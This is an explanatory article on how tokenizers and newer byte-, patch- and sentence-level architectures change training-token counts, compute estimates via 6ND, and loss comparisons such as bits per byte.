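# Comparing AI capability forecasts across architectures with different input units

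## What a training token is and why forecasts depend on it

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers report the size of a training run in tokens. Forecasters multiply that number by model size to estimate how much computation the run used, then use the estimate to predict how capable the model will be. Some laws also set requirements for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Estimating computation from tokens works fairly well as long as all developers split text in about the same way. But some newer designs process text one byte, one group of bytes or one sentence at a time, so "a trillion units of data" can mean very different amounts of text.

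### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, repeatedly, so that the actual continuation gets a higher probability. A small experimental model has tens of millions of parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more. The input unit is the piece of data that the network's main part processes in one step. In most current models it is a token, but it can also be a byte, the eight-bit quantity in which computers store text. An unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two.

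Loss measures how poor a model's predictions are. It is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to each unit that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. A unit to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and a unit to which it gave one chance in 1,024 has a loss of 10 bits.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and training compute (C) is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from model size, data or training compute. In the basic form in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, the loss equals a floor that scaling cannot remove plus a term that shrinks as a power of the scale. The exponent is small for language models,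 so multiplying compute by a large factor lowers loss only modestly. The slope also differs between experimental settings, so the book treats a scaling law as a local empirical model and does not claim that it is universal.

### How byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled other words badly. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) addressed this problem with byte pair encoding (BPE), a data compression technique from 1994. The algorithm starts from single characters or bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in a sample of text, replaces the most frequent pair with a new symbol wherever it occurs, adds that symbol to the vocabulary, and counts again. The developer chooses the number of merges, and the final vocabulary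 size is that number plus the number of starting symbols.

Their toy example uses the words low, lowest, newer and wider, each followed by an end-of-word mark. The algorithm first joins r to the mark, since newer and wider both end that way. It then merges l and o into lo, lo and w into low, and finally e and the r-and-mark symbol into a word-final er. These four merges reduce the total length of the four words from 23 symbols to 15. The word lower, which was not in the sample, now splits into two known pieces, low and er.

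On real text, BPE turns common words into single tokens and leaves rare words in pieces. Sennrich and colleagues applied several schemes to one German corpus. It held 100 million words in 1.75 million distinct forms, far too many for a vocabulary. Splitting the corpus into characters gave 550 million units with a vocabulary of only 3,000. BPE gave 112 million tokens with a vocabulary of 63,000, nearly as short as the word version with a small fraction of its vocabulary. Most language models now use some variant of this method. A tokenizer is the program that applies the learned merges to new text.

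### One text, several counts

Bytes per unit (T) is the average number of bytes that one token or other input unit covers. Dividing the length of a text in bytes by T gives the number of units. Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, measured T on plain English web text for several tokenizers. The BPE tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 models averaged 4.57 bytes per token. SuperBPE, a variant by Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), averaged 6.16, because it can merge text across the spaces between words, so a phrase such as "by the way" can be one token. The same trillion bytes of English is therefore about 219 billion tokens under the Llama 3 tokenizer, about 162 billion under SuperBPE, and a trillion units for a model that takes bytes one at a time.

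T depends on both the tokenizer and the text, which makes it easy to misuse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, gives 3.94 characters per token for the Llama 3 tokenizer on a sample of English. Characters and bytes nearly coincide in English, so the 16% gap between 3.94 and 4.57 comes almost entirely from the choice of sample. Older figures differ too. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes a 96-gigabyte training set containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is roughly 4.2 bytes per token.

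The same is true of commercial models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new tokenizer, it told customers that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) ran the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) through both tokenizers and got 5,039 tokens with the old one and 7,335 with the new one, a factor of 1.46. A 30-page PDF gave a factor of only 1.08, so no single conversion rate would have been right for both documents.

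Bytes are a steadier measure, but not neutral across languages. In the translated sentences that Limisiewicz and colleagues used, the Russian versions had 2.0 times as many bytes as the English, and the Hindi versions had 2.6 times as many.

### From a token count to training compute

The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues introduced it as about six operations per parameter for each token. A later section derives the six and shows where the formula fails for models whose parts run at different rates. For ordinary models it does well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. They had set out to match the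 budget of DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³.

The same work produced a rule of thumb that appears throughout the forecasting literature, which is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The rule is meant to make a run compute-optimal, meaning that its split between model size and data gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute to increase model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens for ten times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their projections pair 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens and 1 trillion parameters with 21.2 trillion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*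 (2025) explains that the ratio stays nearly constant because the fitted exponents for model size and data are almost equal.

Chinchilla was a strong test of the advice. It used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens, and scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison provides little evidence on whether 20 tokens per parameter carries over to other tokenizers, because 94.15% of Chinchilla's vocabulary was the same as Gopher's. Limisiewicz and colleagues varied the input unit and found that the ratio holds only at the bytes per token of a BPE tokenizer, so they restate it in bytes (a later section covers their fit).

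The table applies the formula and the rule to the trillion bytes of English from the example above. The compute column assumes a model with 10 billion parameters, all of which are used once per unit.

| Input unit | Bytes per unit (T) | Units in a trillion bytes | 6ND at 10 billion parameters | Model size at 20 units per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte | 1 | 1,000 billion | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 50 billion |
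| BPE token (Llama 3) | 4.57 | 219 billion | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 11 billion |
| SuperBPE token | 6.16 | 162 billion | 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 8 billion |

The differences in the compute column are real, because a network that runs once per byte does about 4.6 times as much arithmetic on this text as one that runs once per BPE token. The problem is in the last column, because counting the same text in bytes does not justify a model six times larger.

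Even among models that all use tokens, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a loose guide. Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta fitted its own scaling law, which predicted that the optimum for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. Developers also deliberately train smaller models on far more tokens than the optimum, because smaller models are cheaper to run once they have users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. A forecaster who knows only a model's size therefore cannot use the ratio to estimate its training data with any confidence.

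### The chain from compute to capability

A compute-based forecast uses training compute to predict loss, loss to predict test scores, and test scores to predict what a model can do in the world. The input unit affects each of these steps, and it also affects the compute figure if that figure is an estimate.

The number of FLOP in a training run does not depend on which unit of text is counted. Limisiewicz and colleagues mostly measured compute directly, by adding up the multiplications and additions in their runs. Outsiders seldom have that total, so they estimate it as 6ND, where D is the number of units. For a model that groups bytes into larger units, Limisiewicz and colleagues write the approximation as 6N × B/T, where B is the training data in bytes and T is the average number of bytes per unit. Someone who reads that such a model was trained on a trillion bytes, and uses a trillion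 as D, overstates the main network's compute by a factor of T.

Forecasts use a scaling law to predict loss from compute, but the law's constants depend on the tokenizer. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that theirs "depend on the vocabulary size and tokenization" and so have no fundamental meaning. Loss is normally averaged per token, and short tokens are usually easier to predict than long ones, so two models can report different losses while predicting the same text equally well. The common remedy is bits per byte, the model's total loss on a text in bits divided by the text's length in bytes. Extrapolating a scaling law is also risky. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, and they saw signs of curvature that a straight power law would miss.

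From loss to test scores, the best documented forecast is Meta's. Its researchers fitted a line relating training compute to the likelihood that a model gives to the correct answers of a benchmark, using models of up to 10²² FLOP. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that likelihood to accuracy. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the two steps together reached across nearly four orders of magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the final model's score. The S-shaped curve drew on the older Llama 2 models as well as the new ones. Since the Llama 2 tokenizer cuts the same English into about 24% more tokens, a plain average per token would have put the two groups on different scales. (Meta used a normalized likelihood.)

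*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) makes a more recent forecast of the same type. It fits a separate curve for each of 17 tasks and combines them into a single score. For a model not used in the fits, it predicted a score of 0.3837, and the measured score was 0.3865.

These successes come from settings where one team controls the training recipe. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models from 14 million to 600 million parameters with different training strategies all fall on one curve per task when plotted against bits per byte. Loss predicts performance much less well across developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested whether loss on general web text would correctly rank 18 models from six families on six hard reasoning tests. The average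 rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A ranking they built from the models' predictions over worked expert solutions reached 0.81, so the failure is specific to generic loss. Much of it probably reflects differences in the models' training after the main run, though differences between tokenizers may contribute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) adds that some abilities appear to arrive abruptly, because of either a scoring threshold or a true break, and that this undermines any single curve from loss to accuracy.

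The input unit can also affect test scores independently of loss. The tutorial *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows a tokenizer that encodes 127 as one token but 677 as two, so a model has to learn arithmetic from inconsistently split numbers. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that the SuperBPE work found higher test scores with longer tokens even where bits per byte got worse. If that pattern is general, we should not expect two models with equal bits per byte but different units to score the same.

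The last step, from test scores to real-world capability, has no comparable formula, and forecasters rely largely on judgement. This is difficult partly because the evaluations closest to real work are the most expensive. Patel and colleagues mention some that require human experts, running code or an outside experiment. The unit matters here mainly because it affects cost. Anthropic did not change its price per token for Opus 4.7, but Willison expected from his token count that the same text would cost around 40% more.

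## How models group bytes into patches and tokens into concepts

In an ordinary language model, the tokenizer fixes the input unit before training, and every layer processes the same tokens. In several newer designs, small parts of the network read and write bytes or tokens, while a much larger main network processes longer units. Most of the parameters are in the main network, so running it less often saves computation. The data in each training run can also be counted in more than one unit, and in some designs the longer units change size during training.

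### Byte Latent Transformer: a patch starts where the next byte is uncertain

In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters that take raw bytes as input. Their design, BLT, has an encoder, a main network and a decoder. A separate small language model determines where each patch of bytes starts.

That small model has about 100 million parameters and trains on the same kind of data. At each position it gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values of the next byte. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is:

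H(x_i) = −Σ_v p(x_i = v | earlier bytes) · log p(x_i = v | earlier bytes)

Entropy is close to zero when one next byte is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. A new patch starts at every byte whose entropy exceeds a threshold. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", for example, the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but the rest of "Mozart" is easy to predict after the M. In a sentence that mentions George R.R. Martin, both the G and the first e exceed the threshold. The G becomes a patch of one byte, and everything from the e to the end of the name becomes a second patch.

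The rest of the process has three steps:

1. The encoder turns each byte into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the preceding few bytes, and combines the vectors within each patch into a single patch vector.
2. The main network, a transformer like those in ordinary language models, runs once per patch. It sees only patch vectors and does the bulk of the arithmetic.
3. The decoder combines the main network's output with the encoder's byte vectors and predicts the next bytes one at a time.

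The input and output are therefore both bytes, and patches exist only in the middle. Unlike tokens, patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so any string of bytes can be one. This makes their average length easy to change. Pagnoni and colleagues report that Llama 3's tokenizer raised the average token from Llama 2's 3.7 bytes to 4.4, but this required a table of token vectors four times as large. With BLT, they got patches averaging 6 or 8 bytes just by moving the threshold. Limisiewicz and colleagues used BLT for this reason when they varied bytes per unit (T) in their experiments.

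While generating text, BLT must determine at each byte whether to run the main network, so a patch boundary can depend only on the bytes before it. BPE does not have this restriction and may split the same opening letters differently depending on what follows.

### Large Concept Models: one vector per sentence

*Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024) uses a far longer unit, a sentence or part of one. A program first splits each document into sentences and breaks up any that exceed 200 characters. An existing encoder called SONAR then turns each piece into a fixed-size vector. SONAR's developers had trained it, with a matching decoder, largely on translation between English and 200 languages. Barrault and colleagues froze both, so training the new model did not change them.

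The main network receives the vectors of the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next one. SONAR's decoder turns the prediction back into text, in any language it supports. Because the main network processes one vector per sentence rather than tokens or bytes, a five-word sentence takes it as much computation as a thirty-word one.

Predicting a vector differs from predicting a token because there is no list of possible vectors to which the model could assign probabilities. The simplest version of the model was trained to minimize the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one. It performed poorly, probably because many sentences could come next and the average of their vectors may not correspond to any sentence. The 7-billion-parameter version instead uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the earlier sentences.

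The 200-character cap exists because SONAR reconstructs long sentences badly. Even for shorter sentences, a small error in the vector can change the meaning of the decoded text, so a "concept" vector does not reliably hold the idea of its sentence. Barrault and colleagues found that the most fragile cases were typically links, references, identifiers and numbers.

### Dynamic Large Concept Models: learned boundaries between tokens

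Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, let the model learn where its units end. The input is ordinary tokens. In the 2.3-billion-parameter version, a 10-layer encoder turns each token into a vector h_t that also reflects the tokens before it. Two learned matrices then produce q_t = W_q h_t and k_t = W_k h_t, and the probability that a new concept starts at token t is

p_t = (1 − cos(q_{t−1}, k_t)) / 2

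The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A token's boundary probability is therefore near 0 when it resembles the previous token and near 1 when it differs sharply. The first token always starts a concept. During training, the model samples boundaries from a sharpened version of these probabilities. At inference, it places a boundary wherever p_t is at least 0.5.

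The model next averages the token vectors in each segment S_k and widens the result from 1,536 to 3,072 numbers with another learned matrix:

c_k = W_up · (1/|S_k|) · Σ_{t in S_k} h_t

A 16-layer main network processes these concept vectors. A 6-layer decoder then predicts the next token from the token vectors and the concepts formed so far. The model's inputs and outputs are still tokens, so the loss is still an average per token.

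The segments often don't match what a reader would call a concept. With a target of four tokens per concept, one sample sentence splits into "So I", "'ve been trying", "to perfect" and "my morning coffee routine lately." With a target of eight, "was fine, but a" is a single concept.

Qu and colleagues adapted their boundary rule from H-Net, a model that learns to group bytes. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net with nearly the same cosine formula. H-Net keeps only the vector at each boundary, whereas Qu and colleagues average the vectors in each group. H-Net's main network can be another H-Net, which groups the groups. On English text, H-Net mostly learned to put boundaries at spaces, although nothing in its training marked where words begin.

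Both designs need some pressure towards a particular unit size. Without it, the network could start a new unit almost everywhere, which saves nothing, or almost nowhere, which loses information. Qu and colleagues add this term to the training loss, where R is the target number of tokens per concept:

L_aux = R/(R−1) · [(R−1)·F·G + (1−F)·(1−G)] − 1

F is the fraction of tokens that start a concept, and G is the average of the probabilities p_t. When F and G are equal, the expression simplifies to (RF − 1)²/(R − 1), which is zero at F = 1/R and grows on either side. For a target of R = 4, the minimum is at one boundary per four tokens. F comes from yes-or-no decisions, which training cannot adjust smoothly, so the term affects training through G.

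Training minimizes the ordinary prediction loss plus this term multiplied by a weight λ. Because the target R competes with prediction, the trained model's actual number of tokens per concept may differ from R and has to be measured.

### Continuous Autoregressive Language Models: a fixed number of tokens per vector

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, avoid learned boundaries by turning every K tokens into one vector. They first train an autoencoder, a pair of small networks in which one compresses the tokens and the other recovers them. At K = 4 it recovers over 99.9% of tokens correctly. Ten numbers per vector were enough for this, but slight errors in such a compact vector decoded into unrelated text. Shao and colleagues therefore retrained the autoencoder with added noise and 128 numbers per vector, and accuracy stayed above 99.9%. (This figure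 measures copying only. Predicting the next vector is a separate and much harder task.)

Generation then repeats a loop. A small network merges the last K tokens into one input, and the main network processes it. An output module uses the result and some random numbers to produce the next vector in a single pass. The autoencoder's decoder turns that vector into K tokens, which become the next input. Shao and colleagues also tried the simpler method of feeding the predicted vector straight back in, but performance fell noticeably.

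Like the sentence model, this model assigns no explicit probability to text, so its loss cannot be converted to bits per byte. Shao and colleagues propose a substitute score, BrierLM, which the next section covers.

### What "number of training tokens" can refer to

For an ordinary model, the number of training tokens measures how much text the model read, how many units its main network processed, and how many predictions were scored during training. The designs above need a separate number for each of these. The table gives all three for one or two runs of each design. Some of the numbers are reported, and others are calculated from reported batch sizes or average unit lengths.

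| Training run | Text read | Units in the main network | Predictions scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, entropy patches | 4.5 trillion bytes | about 1 trillion patches | 4.5 trillion bytes |
| BLT, patches split at spaces | 6 trillion bytes | about 1 trillion patches | 6 trillion bytes |
| Large Concept Model, 7 billion parameters | 2.7 trillion tokens | 142 billion sentences | 142 billion vectors |
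| Dynamic Large Concept Model, target R = 4 | 1 trillion tokens | 250 billion concepts, if on target | 1 trillion tokens |
| Continuous Autoregressive Language Model, K = 4 | 500 billion tokens | 125 billion vectors | 125 billion vectors |

The two BLT runs show how a single count can mislead. Their main networks ran about equally often, but one model read a third more text because its patches averaged 6.1 bytes and the other's 4.5. Pagnoni and colleagues label the same entropy-patch model with 4.5 trillion bytes in one table and 1 trillion tokens in another, although BLT has no tokens. The token figure makes it easier to compare the model with Llama 3, and it happens to be close to the number of patches. It would not be close if patches averaged 8 bytes.

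H-Net's training data has a similar label. Hwang and colleagues trained the model on the "100B token" subset of a public data set, but H-Net reads text as bytes. If those are GPT-2 tokens, which averaged about 4.6 bytes each on this data, the model read roughly 460 billion bytes. A version with 4.8 bytes per patch would then have run its main network about 95 billion times, and a two-level version with 7.0 bytes per patch about 65 billion times.

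A reported figure can also be ambiguous between the size of a data set and the amount of training. The 142 billion sentences are the Large Concept Model's full data set, and they average 19 tokens each. The reported schedule was 124,000 steps of a million sentences, or about 124 billion sentences, so the model probably did not complete one pass over its data. The data set for the Continuous Autoregressive Language Models holds about 230 billion tokens, of which 15 billion were used to train the autoencoder. Their schedule of 250,000 steps of 2 million tokens comes to 500 billion tokens, or more than two passes over the remaining data.

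Helper models have their own training data. The figures for the sentence model exclude SONAR's data, and BLT's small entropy model is trained separately. The autoencoder adds little compute because it has 75 million parameters, and Shao and colleagues include that compute in their totals. Someone estimating compute from a headline token count would have to check each helper model.

Context length, the amount of earlier text a model can use, has the same problem. Shao and colleagues set it at 2,048 steps for all their models, which is 2,048 tokens for the ordinary models and 8,192 for the version with K = 4.

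### Unit size can drift during training

The table assumes that the Dynamic Large Concept Model met its target of four tokens per concept. Qu and colleagues tested how closely that happens by training two 2.3-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. In one, the loss term compared F and G with the target separately for every sequence of text. In the other, it used the averages over a whole batch, so that one passage could have long concepts if another had short ones. The first model realised 3.15 tokens per concept and the second 3.92. (One sentence in their description gives the target as 2, but the results table and the discussion both give 4.)

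If these averages held throughout training, the first main network processed about 317 billion concepts and the second about 255 billion, so the first took 24% more steps on the same text. An outsider relying on the published target would have assumed 250 billion concepts for both.

In a second experiment, Qu and colleagues tracked the unit size over time and found much larger drift. A learned boundary predictor first compressed sequences of 8,192 tokens to about 2,000 concepts, close to the target. The number then gradually rose and settled at about 4,300, or 1.9 tokens per concept. A fixed rule that placed a boundary wherever the cosine similarity between neighbouring token vectors fell below a set level kept the number near 2,000 throughout. The prediction loss had no direct influence on that rule.

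Qu and colleagues attribute the creep to a conflict between the two parts of the loss. Merging tokens discards information, so the prediction loss favours shorter concepts, and they argue that this effect is much stronger than that of the compression term. The formula makes this plausible. With a target of 4 and a realised value of 3.15, the compression term is only about 0.02 when F equals G, even before multiplication by λ, so a small improvement in prediction would outweigh it.

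Learned patches of bytes also miss their target sizes. Hwang and colleagues set a target of 6 bytes per patch and got 4.8 in a model with 680 million parameters and 4.7 in one with 1.3 billion. They note that these sizes are close to the average length of a GPT-2 token. With two nested levels of patches and a combined target of 9 bytes, they got about 7. They also found that the amount of compression fluctuated severely during training when they removed a component that smooths the effect of uncertain boundaries.

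Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) got different values in a later replication, *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*. They trained H-Nets of the same two sizes with the same target of 6, and measured 5.58 bytes per patch in the smaller model and 4.35 in the larger. The smaller model's patches were 16% longer than in the original work, although the design was nominally the same. With one run per size, it is hard to tell whether model size matters or the result varies from run to run.

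Raising the target size has a limited effect on the realised size. In the 350-million-parameter models, fixed targets of 7, 8 and 9 bytes produced averages of 5.11, 5.42 and 5.68 bytes, so a 29% increase in the target raised the average by 11%.

Dang and colleagues also change the target on purpose during training. It stays at 5 bytes for the first 60% of training and then rises gradually to 6.5, so that the model starts with short, easy patches. The two main models ended at 4.52 and 4.37 bytes. For a run like this, dividing the total bytes by the final average would give the wrong number of main-network steps, even if that average were measured perfectly. The developer would need to add up the patches during training, which is easy, but an outsider cannot reconstruct the total. Methods that learn boundaries using a loss that controls compression are still being developed, for example in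 *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026), so this is likely to remain a practical issue.

BLT is safer in this respect because a separate small model sets its patch boundaries, so training the main network cannot move them. But its patches do change with context. Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches grew longer in repetitive text such as multiple-choice questions, because repeated material is easy to predict and so has lower entropy. For their largest entropy-patch run, they cleared the small model's context at every new line and switched to starting a patch when entropy jumps relative to the previous byte. After training, they lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 for the benchmark tests, which improved results but required more steps. The 4.5-byte average therefore applies to training and overstates the patch size in those tests.

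### Unit size also varies with content

Even a model that meets its target on average uses different unit sizes for different material. Qu and colleagues measured the average number of tokens per concept for six kinds of text:

| Content | Target 2 | Target 4 | Target 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual English | 1.76 | 3.53 | 7.47 |
| Technical English | 1.92 | 3.85 | 10.58 |
| Casual Chinese | 1.76 | 4.36 | 8.38 |
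| Technical Chinese | 1.76 | 3.27 | 6.09 |
| Code | 1.98 | 3.66 | 6.14 |
| Mathematics and science | 1.91 | 4.41 | 7.42 |

The longest average exceeds the shortest by 13% at a target of 2, 35% at 4 and 74% at 8. Qu and colleagues attribute this variation to the model adapting to the density of each kind of text, grouping code into shorter units than prose. The evidence for this is weak, because code has the longest concepts at a target of 2, and technical English goes from third longest at 4 to longest at 8. The researchers acknowledge that the ranking fluctuates. The table does show that no single value of R holds across all kinds of content.

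These figures are in tokens, so they do not measure how much text a concept covers. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes, and the tokenizer compresses Chinese and English differently. Comparing concepts across languages in bytes would require T for each language as well as R.

With the same combined target of 9, Hwang and colleagues' larger two-level H-Net models averaged 6.9 bytes per patch on English, 5.81 on Chinese and 7.23 on code, with a separate model trained for each. Patch size can vary more with simpler methods. Splitting at spaces gave an average of 3.38 bytes on Chinese, which has no spaces between words, and 7.97 on code, which has many. The Llama 3 tokenizer averaged about 3.6 bytes on both, well below its usual figure for English.

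Sentences also vary in length, although their boundaries are fixed before training. In the test sets that Barrault and colleagues used, the median short story had 56 tokens in 5 sentences, or about 11 tokens per sentence. The median Wikipedia article had 312 tokens in 9 sentences, or about 35 per sentence.

A unit size measured on one mixture of data may not hold for another, as with ordinary tokenizers. Qu and colleagues trained on half English web text, a quarter Chinese web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. A developer who used the same architecture and target on mostly code would probably get a different number of concepts from a trillion tokens and use a different amount of computation.

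## Making prediction losses comparable

Loss per token depends on how much text each token covers, so comparisons between models with different input units usually use bits per byte instead. This measure works for any model that assigns an explicit probability to text. It has several limits, but most are small or avoidable. Models that output vectors need a different score, and the evidence for the main candidate is much weaker than the evidence for bits per byte.

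### Why loss per token misleads

Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is computed from loss per token, so it has the same problem.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) demonstrates the problem using untrained models. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every entry in its vocabulary, so with V entries its loss is log₂ V bits per token. That is 8 bits for a byte-level model with 256 entries, 17.0 bits for the Llama 3 tokenizer with 128,000, and 17.6 bits for a SuperBPE vocabulary of 200,000. Ranking the three by loss per token would put the byte-level model far ahead, although none of them has learned anything.

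The same thing happens with trained models. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) varied the vocabulary size while keeping the rest of the model the same size, and compared the final losses with scores on seven tests of common sense, reading and school science. Models with a higher loss per token tended to score better, because larger vocabularies raised the loss per token but also improved the models.

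### Deriving bits per byte

The probability of a token sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking −log₂ turns the product into a sum, so the total loss on a text of n tokens is

L = −Σ log₂ p(t_i | earlier tokens) = −log₂ P(t_1, …, t_n)

L depends only on the probability of the whole sequence, however many steps the model took to produce it. Ten predictions with probability 1/2 cost 10 bits, and so does a single prediction with probability 1/1,024. Bits per byte is L divided by B, the length of the text in bytes:

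bits per byte = L/B = (n/B) × (L/n) = loss per token / T

Many papers report loss in nats, which use natural logarithms. To convert nats to bits, one also divides by ln 2, or about 0.693. *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to 18,523 held-out documents to compare models with different tokenizations.

T must be measured on the evaluation text itself. The two figures for the Llama 3 tokenizer on English in the first section differ by 16%, and using the wrong one would put an error of the same size into the score, much larger than most differences between competing designs.

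The table uses invented losses for three models on the same million bytes of English, with the values of T that Limisiewicz and colleagues measured.

| Input unit | Units | Loss per unit | Perplexity | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 token | 219,000 | 4.00 bits | 16 | 875,000 bits | 0.875 |
| SuperBPE token | 162,000 | 5.00 bits | 32 | 812,000 bits | 0.812 |
| Byte | 1,000,000 | 0.90 bits | 1.9 | 900,000 bits | 0.900 |

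The SuperBPE model has a higher loss per token than the Llama 3 model and twice its perplexity, but it uses 7% fewer bits to encode the text. It would use more bits than the Llama 3 model only if its loss exceeded 5.39 bits per token (4.00 × 6.16/4.57). The byte model has by far the lowest loss per unit but the highest loss in bits per byte.

The total loss, L, is about the number of bits a compression program would need to store the text using the model's probabilities. A score of 0.875 bits per byte therefore corresponds to compressing the text to about a ninth of its original size.

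### The vocabulary-normalised loss

Tao and colleagues needed a loss that would let them compare vocabularies when fitting scaling laws. They divided the probability that the model gives to each token by f, the token's overall frequency in the tokenized corpus:

L_u = −(1/n) · Σ log [ p(t_i | earlier tokens) / f(t_i) ]

Unigram-normalized loss is the model's loss per token minus the loss of a unigram model, which ignores context and predicts each token from its frequency alone. It is normally negative, and lower is better. Predicting a rare token well lowers it more than predicting a common one equally well, which is meant to offset the higher loss that comes with a large vocabulary. With this adjustment, Tao and colleagues found that lower losses went with higher scores on the seven tests, as expected.

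The adjustment does not remove the effect of the tokenizer, however. Schaeffer and Koyejo rewrite the formula as

L_u = T × (bits per byte of the model − bits per byte of the unigram model)

with the loss in bits. All three quantities on the right change with the tokenizer. To see how the ranking can flip, suppose that a unigram model has a loss of 10.0 bits per token with the Llama 3 vocabulary and 10.8 with SuperBPE. The normalised loss of the Llama 3 model in the table is then 4.0 − 10.0 = −6.0, and that of the SuperBPE model is 5.0 − 10.8 = −5.8. The Llama 3 model now looks better, although it needs more bits for the same text. The reason is that its unigram model is worse, at 2.19 bits per byte against 1.75, so there is more room to improve on it.

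The main evidence that the two measures agree was a correlation of 0.989 between the normalised loss and bits per character, which on a single text is a constant multiple of bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published plot and labelled each with its model size, from 33 million to 1.13 billion non-vocabulary parameters. Nearly all of the correlation arises because larger models do better on both measures. Among models of the same size, where only the vocabulary differs, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. After they subtracted the average for each size, the overall correlation was 0.057.

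The best vocabulary size also depended on the measure. For each model size, the normalised loss was lowest at a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, whereas bits per character was lowest at 96,256, the largest that Tao and colleagues tried. This does not show that the largest vocabulary is the best use of compute, because Tao and colleagues appear to have trained each group for the same number of steps. If so, the models with larger vocabularies were also trained on more text and had more parameters.

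It does weaken the main result of *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, that Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model should have had a vocabulary of at least 216,000 tokens rather than 32,000, because that estimate depends on the normalised loss. Tao and colleagues also have some direct evidence, since raising the vocabulary of a 3-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 43,000 tokens increased its ARC Challenge score from 29.1 to 32.0 with the same compute. But Schaeffer and Koyejo point out that this compares one trained model per vocabulary, and that the fitted law predicts almost the same loss for both.

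The normalised loss is safe but unnecessary for comparing models that share a tokenizer, because it differs from the ordinary loss on a given text by a constant. Bits per byte is the better default when the tokenizers differ.

### The tokenizer's contribution to the score

Schaeffer and Koyejo also object to the common description of bits per byte as "tokenizer-agnostic", because even an untrained model's score depends on the tokenizer. That score is log₂ V / T, where V is the vocabulary size and T is the average number of bytes per token. It is 8 for bytes, about 3.7 for the Llama 3 tokenizer and about 2.9 for SuperBPE. Untrained models using ordinary BPE and SuperBPE differed by 0.88 bits per byte at the same vocabulary size of 200,000. Among BPE tokenizers, the untrained score was lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian.

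These differences arise because BPE builds its vocabulary from frequent strings, so picking tokens at random produces common words more often than picking bytes at random. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into fixed blocks of k bytes and includes every possible block in its vocabulary, that vocabulary doesn't reflect which strings are frequent, and an untrained model that uses it scores exactly 8 bits per byte for every k.

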